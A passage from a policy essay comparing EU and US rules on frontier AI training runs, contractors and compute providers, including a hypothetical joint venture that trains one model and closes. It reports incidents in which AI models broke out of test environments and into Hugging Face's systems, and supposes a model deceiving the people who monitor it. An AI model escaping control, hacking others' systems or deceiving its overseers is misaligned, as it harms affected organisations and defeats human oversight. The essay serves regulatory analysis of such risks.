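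The requests show the rule working more or less as intended. The AI Office could write to two companies and require answers from both. However, its power to demand documents under Article 91 covers only model providers, not a firm like Irregular that only tests other companies' models. If OpenAI and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what their shared contractor had told them, the AI Office could only ask the contractor to help voluntarily.

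Contractors' staff can report problems themselves. The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists contractors among the tool's intended users. An engineer who noticed that a test network was open could report it anonymously. But the tool depends on somebody choosing to use it, and the engineer might well not realise that a network fault was something to report to the AI Office.

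The AI Office is also small for the job. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that it recently gained 38 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This favours a rule with few responsible parties, because an office of that size could question a few dozen providers but probably not all their suppliers.

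### Models that stay inside the company

The rule is hardest to apply to a model that its developer never releases. This became a practical problem in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an internal research model played the largest confirmed part. Anthropic's incidents also involved an unreleased research model.

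In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model used only inside the company as placed on the market, and so covered by the Act, if that use is essential to something the company supplies to outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service behind the scenes would probably qualify. A model that writes code for the company's next model is harder to classify, because it may be very useful for a future product without being essential to any present one.

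Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read the Act as covering internal models and tests them against several objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research and development. The wording of Article 3 is another obstacle, because making a model available means supplying it, and a company does not ordinarily supply something to itself.

If a company has no plan to release a model and no internal use of the kind the Commission describes, it apparently does not have to give notice, however large the training run. A company might also honestly be undecided about Europe for months. Under the Commission's approach, the two-week notice period would presumably start only when it decided to release the model there.

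For models that do reach the market, the Commission has a fairly good answer to the complaint that its rule comes too late. It counts a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run and includes later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider". The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that life. The provider is therefore responsible for contractors' training tasks and test networks, even if the contractors themselves have no duties.

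On the Commission's view, the January incident is part of the life of a marketed model, because Anthropic later released the model involved, Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's mistake with a research model that Anthropic kept to itself might fall outside the Act, even though the danger to the organisations on the other end of the connection was much the same.

Officials have tried to close this gap, with some difficulty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Punto Informatico reports a narrower statement from a Commission official, who told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews'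 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the Act's coverage of escaped models as an open question.

The official's position would let the Commission act after an escape but would do little to prevent one, because the duties to assess risk and secure the model would begin only once it had escaped. The position also fits the text poorly, since breaking into another company's computers is hard to describe as supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI or Anthropic would have a respectable case if either challenged it in court.

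The American rule does better here, because a company that initiates a large enough run is a frontier developer whatever it plans to do with the model. The EU could borrow this for the notice by applying Article 52 to whoever initiates the run, and keep the rest of the Act tied to the market. The notice would then cover models that the company never means to sell. A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published, proposes requiring notice when a company commits resources to pretraining. By then the lead company will usually have arranged its chips and much of its data, so it could also name the main contractors.

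## Whether duties should follow the training run or the permanent company

A rule requiring notice whenever a company commits resources to pretraining would attach a duty to a single training run. Most of the American duties attach to a company and continue from year to year, whatever it is training. For a developer like OpenAI, the choice makes little difference to who must report, because the same company starts every run and will probably still exist to answer questions about old ones. The choice matters more when several companies set up an organisation for one run and then close it, or when the danger comes from something a company does between runs.

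### Organisations that are meant to end

Lundin and Söderholm (1995), in *A theory of the temporary organization*, complained that mainstream management theory treated the firm as eternal and had little to say about projects. They based their own account on a project's limited time, the task that justifies its existence, the team that comes together for that task, and the transition, or change, it should bring about. They called a project's planned ending "institutionalized termination". A permanent firm has no such ending and tries to survive, which gives it a reason to keep good records and protect its reputation.

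A training run fits this description fairly well. It has a schedule, because keeping tens of thousands of chips longer than planned is expensive, and it has one task. Its team includes the lead company's engineers, the data centre's staff and people at several suppliers. The transition turns a large collection of text into a working set of weights. Like a building, the weights remain in use after the team has gone, but people can also copy, move and further train them.

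Most frontier runs so far have taken place inside a permanent company. *The role of transition in temporary organizations* (2013) describes this arrangement, in which a temporary organisation operates within a permanent one. When the run ends, its engineers move to the next run, and their files stay on the company's servers.

Projects that join several firms are different, and Jörg Sydow and Timo Braun argued in 2018 that researchers had paid them too little attention. When such a project ends, each firm keeps its own records. After a training run, the compute provider would have the usage logs, the tester would have its transcripts, and the data supplier would have the instructions it gave its graders. Some contracts would require a supplier to delete what it held. An investigator could need to visit half a dozen companies to reconstruct what happened, and might find that none of them considered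 the model its own.

Anthropic could trace the January 2026 incident months later because the company still existed and had kept the transcripts. If a company created only for that model had closed in the spring, probably nobody would have investigated the incident.

Projects also change as they go. *The theory of temporary organization three decades later* (Sydow, Lundin and colleagues, 2025) defines "project plasticity" as a project's ability to change substantially while those involved still see it as the same project, and illustrates it with a construction project that joined several organisations. Similarly, a lead company might replace its data supplier, add a long stage of reinforcement learning and double the computing power, and everyone would still call it the same training run. A registration filed before the start would by then be badly out of date unless somebody had a duty to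 amend it.

This literature is about managing projects, and it doesn't settle who should answer to a regulator. But it does show that any duty placed on a temporary organisation is vulnerable, because the members intend the organisation to disappear.

### The case for registering runs

The best argument for run-based duties is that runs are easy to count. A regulator with a register of runs would know how many were under way, how large they were and who had started them. It could ask questions before training began, when the answers might still affect the run. A single entry could also list every main contractor, which the disclosure statements in Illinois and New York don't do.

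Training compute is a convenient trigger for such a register. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that for a given type of model it correlates strongly with what the model can do. It also argues that a high threshold automatically spares small developers, because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

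*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that very large pretraining runs made the industry unusually visible. These runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators could find the companies by tracking those resources. Researchers could also predict roughly how capable a model would be from what went into it, which gave governments some time to prepare.

The United States came close to having a register of this kind. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats this term as one of several overlapping names for the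 most advanced systems. Until the department wrote its own definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected that work from theft and tampering, and who owned and held the weights. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The order placed a separate duty on anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun using these powers.

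In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to tell the bureau about any run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months, then answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for several more quarters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

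The proposal had no revenue test, so a new company with a single run would have had to report like any other. The six months' warning was also useful, but the fixed reporting dates were a weakness. A company with 60,000 of the chips in the earlier example could file its report on 15 April and decide a week later to start a run. It would pass 10^26 operations in about 48 days and could finish before its next report was due on 15 July. A duty to register before starting a run would avoid this.

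The bureau's proposal also left the problem of the disappearing company mostly unsolved. Confirming every quarter that nothing has changed takes little work, but a company that has dissolved may leave no one to do it.

### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that duties should depend on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. They accept that some rules should still concern particular models, but want those rules to be part of a regime for the company as a whole. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office shortly after they wrote the paper.

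Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that training compute is getting harder to count. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, people assumed that pretraining used about 99% of the total. By 2025 observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20%, and they expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computing that generates synthetic data, and whether to count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. They also ask what happens if a model keeps learning after its release, or if a covered model produces a more efficient design for a smaller one. Each question has several reasonable answers, and states could choose different ones.

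The European Commission has since answered some of these questions. Its guidelines count the computing used to generate non-public synthetic data, for example. But the answers take many pages, and companies near the threshold have a reason to prefer whichever reading keeps them below it.

The more important part of their case is that some risks don't belong to any one training run, so a register of runs would not reveal them. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, allowing a foreign government to steal it and train its own powerful model. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures.

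Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a weaker model with knowledge of private data on biological threats and a very capable agent without that knowledge. If the developer lets the agent query the weaker model, the risk depends on the developer's internal arrangements. Separate reports on the two training runs could be accurate and still omit this risk.

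Regulators can approve a drug as a product because the manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a pill that has left the factory riskier. They supervise banks as companies because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Frontier AI seems closer to banking in this respect, since a developer can change a model's safeguards, tools and instructions at any time.

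A company-based rule would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would also report big decisions, whether it called them a new model, an update or a new form of training.

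Some recent oversight proposals apply to the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing among different uses. Governor Newsom's recommendations for California, which are not yet law, include a limit on how much computing a company may devote to AI-run research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Such a limit needs a company-wide total, because a developer could otherwise avoid the limit by splitting the research into many small jobs.

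One difficulty with overseeing a whole company is that it exposes the auditor to far more commercial secrets than a question about one run would. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this would keep useful information from other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

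### Objections to a company test

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their spending among several legal entities so that none reaches the threshold, but they say courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat closely connected firms as one employer, and banking regulators consider who has common control. They add that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an evasive arrangement would be easy to spot.

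This reply works better for a company that splits itself up than for independent companies that join together. The usual tests depend on control by a parent or a common owner. A venture owned equally by three companies may have neither, and the companies may have chosen equal shares for ordinary reasons.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, who would be too small for a company test to cover. They say they have no very good answer to this. But they think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary even then, because those companies would have the most capable models and the newest risks.

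A spending threshold can also go out of date. The sample threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 billion every nine days or so. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. It might have fallen below the threshold that year, although salaries and other research costs would also have counted.

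Another option, which seems the most direct, is to use what a model can do as the trigger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have federal experts maintain a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it as the technology changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A trigger based on a company's spending avoids this problem because spending doesn't depend on how hard the company looks.

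Others want to borrow more from finance and create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. A proposal in Lawfare would make such a body's rules legally binding on all frontier developers, subject to appeal. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body, or that its rules would stifle the industry. According to the proposal, careful governance design can limit both problems. Somebody would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

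### Frontier models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, weakened the case for the present run-size trigger on 4 December 2026. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

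*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models were therefore below the threshold even under the state laws' broad way of counting.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the state laws, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. A company whose models all stayed below that threshold would not be a frontier developer, however much it earned or spent.

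Even for a company the laws cover, several duties apply only to models above the threshold. California requires a transparency report for a frontier model, and in Counsel Stack's copy of the definitions, every kind of critical safety incident involves a frontier model. So a developer might have to report an accident with its largest model but not the same accident with a smaller, nearly as capable one. Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, was probably below the threshold.

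McCandlish argued that the threshold had also kept the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that the state's law did not cover the break-in. But lowering the threshold would probably not have been enough to cover it, because California counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops the injury requirement.

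Kaplan's post was a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower figure is better. It is not the same as a count of operations, but Kaplan's figures show what can go wrong with any trigger that looks mainly at pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives them for several OpenAI models, alongside scores on a capability index where higher is better:

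| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. Kaplan prefers a mixture of measures, including capability tests after training, outside auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. Most of these work only if a regulator can keep going back to the same company.

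One response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers since June, and McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The change would match the American threshold to the EU's but cover many more runs. That would matter less if the heavier duties still depended on the size of the company, as they do in the state laws.

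The federal bill would make this correction difficult. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the responsible official "increase" the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official must take better algorithms into account when setting the threshold, and these have let capable models fall below it. Since the bill would also displace state rules on the subject, Congress would probably have to pass another law to cover those models. The word "increase" seems worth changing before the bill advances.

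### Three owners, one run and no revenue

Suppose a bank, a carmaker and a drug company want an AI model, and none of them has trained a large one. In January 2027 they set up a company, Newco, and each buys a third of its shares for $400 million. No founder can appoint a majority of the board or give Newco orders. Newco hires fifty engineers, rents a data centre, and spends the $1.2 billion on a single run of 2 × 10^26 operations. In September it gives each founder a copy of the model. It closes in December without ever having sold anything.

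Newco is a frontier developer under all the American texts, because it trained a model above the threshold. Whether it is also a large frontier developer depends on money.

Newco falls below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, since it didn't exist in 2026 and earns nothing in 2027. The founders may each have tens of billions in revenue, but that revenue counts only if they are affiliates, which depends on control. California's definitions don't explain what control means. A regulator could argue that a founder who can veto major decisions controls Newco, but a veto is weaker than the power to direct the company.

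New York and Illinois have a better argument. They could treat the three founders as a group acting in concert, which plainly controls Newco. The founders' combined revenue would then count, though this reading is somewhat strained.

Under the federal bill, a large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the previous 36 months, assessed on the first day of each month. Newco meets the spending test before its run is over, but it is not a large developer because it fails the revenue test. The spending test can therefore only exempt companies that have revenue, and no amount of spending can bring in a company that has none.

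The bill's definition of an affiliate is also oddly narrow. California's definition covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", but the bill mentions only control through an intermediary. On a literal reading, a parent that owned a developer directly would not be its affiliate. This is probably a drafting error, which a court might correct, but Congress could do so more easily.

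If the founders are not affiliates, the result is as follows.

| Duty or sanction | State laws | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when Newco deploys the model | Remains | Remains |
| Critical safety incident report | Remains | Remains |
| Published safety framework | Falls away | Falls away |
| Quarterly summary of risk from internal use | Falls away | Falls away |
| Disclosure statement | Falls away in New York and Illinois | Falls away |
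| Yearly outside audit | Falls away in Illinois | Falls away |
| Main civil penalties | Fall away in New York and Illinois | Remain, up to $1 million per violation per day |

Most of the duties that disappear would have let a regulator learn about Newco while it was still training. The transparency report is not due until Newco gives the founders their copies, three months before Newco closes. Newco might avoid even that report by describing the handover as evaluation.

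The outcome also depends on how the founders describe their payments. If they buy shares, the $1.2 billion is capital and Newco has no revenue, but if they pay it as fees for training a model, it is presumably revenue. Newco would then become a large developer within weeks under the federal bill, but not until January 2028 under the state test, by which time it would have closed. Safety duties shouldn't depend on a choice that the founders' accountants will probably make for tax reasons.

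A test based on spending alone would solve most of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one, so Newco would qualify in January, before its run began. But if Newco divided the same budget equally between 2027 and 2028, it would not qualify in either year. Combining their test with the bill's 36-month period would fix this. The combined test would also cover some start-ups that have raised a lot of money and earned nothing, which seems fair, since a company with a billion dollars for training can afford an auditor.

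In the EU, Newco's lack of revenue would make no difference, but the AI Act might not cover a model that the founders kept for internal use.

### After the company closes

Suppose that in March 2028 the drug company's staff find that the model has been deceiving the people who monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the model had deceived Newco this way during training, Newco would have had to report it. But the federal bill's 72-hour deadline, like the one in Illinois, depends on what the developer learns, and Newco no longer has anyone who could learn of the deception. The drug company knows about it, but must report it only if it counts as a developer itself.

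A regulator could argue that the founders initiated the run when they agreed on its size and starting date. That argument may well be right, but the regulator could make it only after learning of the problem.

The federal bill would also do little to preserve Newco's records. It requires a large developer to keep its full audit report for as long as one of its frontier models is deployed, plus five years, but Newco never needed an audit and so has no report to keep. Newco would have to keep for five years whatever it had redacted from its transparency report, but the bill doesn't specify who must do this if the company closes sooner. The bill also doesn't require a developer like Newco to keep test transcripts or training logs, which an investigator would want most.

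Ordinary company law helps a little. A corporation that dissolves in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, continues to exist for at least three years so that people can sue it and it can settle its affairs. A state could therefore sue the company over a false report, but the company would have no staff and perhaps no money, and the state still could not make it monitor a model now running at three other firms.

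The federal bill addresses successors in its provision on emergency orders but not in its reporting duties. An emergency order to suspend work on a model would bind the developer's affiliates, successors and assigns, along with anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model. The government could therefore have some power to stop the founders from using Newco's model, but the order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer, which would be difficult after December.

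The duties could follow the weights, so that anyone who received the model from a closing developer would take over the developer's duty to report. This would place the duty on someone who can see how the model behaves. But if there were three holders, each might assume that another had reported, and none would necessarily have the training records.

A simpler rule would require a run's organisers to register it before it started and name a permanent company to keep the records and file any later reports. For most runs this would be the lead company, and the entry would take a minute to complete. Newco's founders would have to choose one of themselves or pay somebody else to do it. A self-regulatory body could hold the records if the industry formed one, since it would presumably outlast most of its members.

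The founders would need to settle this before training began, while they still needed each other's money, because by December each would have its own copy of the model and little reason to volunteer for the duties.

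## The view that contractors and compute providers should have duties of their own

With a permanent company named for each run, a regulator would know whom to ask, but that company may not know the answer. Irregular had built the open networks, and a compute provider can measure how much computing a customer rents without asking the customer. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to give these other firms legal duties as well.

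### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming either whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He thought it better to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly, and then to examine that official's excuses.

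The American rule for frontier developers looks a lot like blaming whoever is at the top. The resemblance matters less for reporting than for blame, because a legislature can decide in advance who must file a report, whether or not that company would deserve blame for an accident. Thompson later moved in a similar direction in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposing to designate overseers in advance.

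Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, applied the problem to AI systems that several organisations produce together. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm usually knows its own customers and suppliers, and perhaps their customers and suppliers, but not much further. A firm that does not know who might later ask it for an explanation does not know which records to keep. The paper is mostly about companies that build products on somebody else's AI service, but a data firm like Mercor has an equally limited view of the supply chain in a training run.

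For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners about what they thought their own responsibilities were. The practitioners came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and most interviews lasted about an hour. The companies ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. After the interviews, Widder and Nafus wrote notes on the themes and discussed them every week.

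The interviewees agreed that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job. One made general tools and compared this to making the equipment that makes pipes, which someone else then turns into gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation demo from existing parts and left the client who would deploy it to deal with any bias. A third, who worked on virtual reality software for defence clients, was much closer to the users but was glad that programme managers dealt with them. Widder and Nafus blame much of this on modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole.

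One exception was an engineer who watched videos of garment workers whose movements a client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Nearly half of the interviewees also brought up privacy laws or similar rules, and Widder and Nafus think such rules gave developers a shared way to recognise some harms. This gives some support to the case for putting legal duties on suppliers, because it suggests that a law can change what people see as part of their job.

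The study is small, though, and Widder and Nafus found some interviewees through existing contacts. They did the interviews before ChatGPT came out and did not focus on contractors working on frontier runs. A testing firm like Irregular, which is paid to look for dangers, may well think differently from someone who writes general-purpose tools.

Later work mostly agrees with the diagnosis. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find the point of failure and each firm can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists gaps between organisations among the conditions that make accountability impossible. That seems too pessimistic about reporting, since a legislature can always specify who must report.

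*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) is more useful here because it separates the reasons a regulated company may not learn of a risk its suppliers created. The suppliers may keep the information confidential, they may not know about the risk themselves, or the risk may appear only when somebody combines several suppliers' work. A duty to report helps directly with confidentiality, but a supplier cannot report risks it does not know about. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping one company primarily responsible.

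### Passing the duty down by contract

The least disruptive way to share duties is the flow-down clause. A lead company that must report certain incidents within 72 hours could require its testers, by contract, to tell it about any unexpected network connection within 24 hours. Widder and Nafus similarly propose that customers routinely question their suppliers and back the questions with contractual obligations, as buyers of physical goods often do.

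This approach is attractive because the lead company can fit each clause to the work. A company that rents out chips can have quite different terms from one that recruits chemists to write problems, and the parties can change those terms without waiting for new legislation.

However, the regulator is not a party to the contract. If a tester keeps quiet about a fault, normally only the lead company can complain, and it may prefer that nobody hears about the fault. Cobbe and colleagues point out that big cloud companies typically offer small customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts, so a small lead company may not get the clause.

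A law can require companies to pass duties on to their contractors by contract. Under EU data protection law, a company that hires another to handle personal data must put certain terms in the contract, and the hired firm must pass the same duties on to any firm it hires. The state frontier laws do not require anything like this of developers. The federal bill has a similar rule, but only for subcontractors of the organisations that verify developers' work. American defence contracts go further and require subcontractors to report some incidents directly to the government.

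### Sharing the duty

Under EU data protection law, a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Companies that decide this together are joint controllers, and they must agree which of them will carry out which duties.

The EU's Court of Justice has read this broadly. In 2018 it held that an education company with a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook, although the company never had access to the visitors' personal data. A year later it held that a clothing retailer with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook then did with it. Cobbe and colleagues add that the court looks at the facts rather than the roles companies give themselves in contracts.

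If frontier AI laws worked this way, Anthropic and Irregular would probably share responsibility for their tests, since one wrote the prompts and the other built the networks. Irregular would have no responsibility for the training data. A partner that helped choose the size of the model would share responsibility for the training, even if the contract called it a supplier. This would match responsibility to control much better than a rule that makes one company responsible for everything.

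Such duties would not apply to every contractor. A data firm that follows its customer's instructions looks more like a "processor", which in data protection law is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf.

A more serious difficulty is that joint controllers have to agree on who does what, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that it is unclear how firms can do that if they do not know about each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had an arrangement with Irregular, but none with one another about its tests. Three separate pairs of companies would have been responsible for parts of a single problem.

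The law could hold two companies liable until one of them files the report, so that neither leaves it to the other. But a small tester would then face much the same penalties as a customer worth hundreds of times as much, and some testers might leave the business.

### Giving the supplier a duty of its own

A legislature could instead write the supplier's duty into the statute, so that it would not depend on the lead company's contract or goodwill. A supplier with several affected customers could then report on all of them at once.

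Telephone companies already have duties of this kind. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo's role was to carry the calls, but phone companies have their own duties to check callers, so the regulator could pursue Lingo as well as the person who ordered the calls.

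The frontier laws depend on the size of a run, which a supplier may not know, so the lead company might have to tell its suppliers in writing when their work is for a covered model. Alternatively, the duty could depend on something the supplier can see for itself. For example, a tester surely knows when a customer has given it access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, whatever the run's FLOP count.

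The federal bill would already require one kind of paid contractor to report on its customers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would send its assessments to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A testing firm like Irregular would have these duties only if it became a licensed verification organisation. To get a licence, it would have to be independent of the AI industry, which might be difficult for a company that depends on AI developers' fees.

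### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider knows who is paying, what type of chip the customer is renting, how many, and for how long. It can also roughly estimate how hard the chips are working from their power use and network traffic.

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can tell from such non-confidential information how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model). Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from a model's users rises and falls during the day.

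Suppose a customer rents 30,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 120 days. At their rated speed, the chips could perform at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. But if the customer uses a third of the chips to serve an existing model, only about 8.3 × 10^25 operations go into training, which is below the threshold. The provider can calculate a firm upper limit but can only guess how many operations went into training.

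The customer could also rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers, since training one model in several places is harder but possible. Each provider would see about 4 × 10^25 operations and have no reason to think that anyone was near 10^26. A reporting threshold for providers would therefore have to be well below the one for developers, and an official would have to add up the operations they report.

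The provider cannot tell from any of this whether the model is dangerous, because it does not normally see the training data, the test results or the model's attempts to game its rewards.

There is also no second source of information when the lead company owns its data centre, because it would be reporting on itself. A separate provider may be a competitor. Cobbe and colleagues describe how Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing to other AI companies while offering their own AI. A law requiring these companies to inspect their customers' training jobs would give them a pretext to study their competitors, so it seems wise to limit any duty to the information they already need for billing and security.

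### Proposals to make providers check and report

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are and look out for suspicious ones. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed the same for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. The US government would set a computing threshold, adjust it over time, and require providers to keep records and report high-risk customers. Providers can suspend a customer's access at any time, which is an advantage over controls on chip sales because shipped chips are hard to take back.

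*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed a larger role for providers. They would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against customers who broke the rules. Keeping records seems fairly uncontroversial, but acting against a customer is more controversial because the provider would be cutting off a business on evidence that may be little more than a chip count.

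President Biden's 2023 executive order adopted part of this idea by telling the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The government would then have received reports on particular training runs from someone other than the developer. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

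The June 2024 version of California's vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster, whether their customers were foreign or domestic. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator needed written policies for several checks, including whether a prospective customer intended to deploy such a model on the cluster. The duty to report safety incidents stayed with the developer, and the definition of a developer expressly excluded computing clusters.

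The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December, would have required providers to report to the government themselves. Owners of large data centres would have reported their names and the centres' locations. Cloud companies and chip sellers would have collected foreign customers' names, internet addresses and ownership details, and reported customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Failing to comply would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Its customer checks would not have applied to an American lead company renting from an American provider, and the data centre's report would not have covered what anyone was training there.

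Both bills also set a rather high threshold for a covered facility, at 10^20 operations a second. Reaching it would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% of their rated speed. The 30,000-chip cluster falls well below the threshold, although it can do the same work in 96 days. A developer could therefore have stayed outside the facility rules in both bills by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

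A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced American AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Owners need to know who their customers are to tell whether they need a licence, so the rule encourages much the same checks as the proposals above. But the requirement depends on who the customer is, so it would not apply to a purely American run.

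### What an emergency order does to a contractor

The federal bill would bind contractors more directly than any of the state laws, but only through prohibitions. Under the U.S. House text, an emergency order would apply to outside companies that take part in the suspended work "with actual notice of the order".

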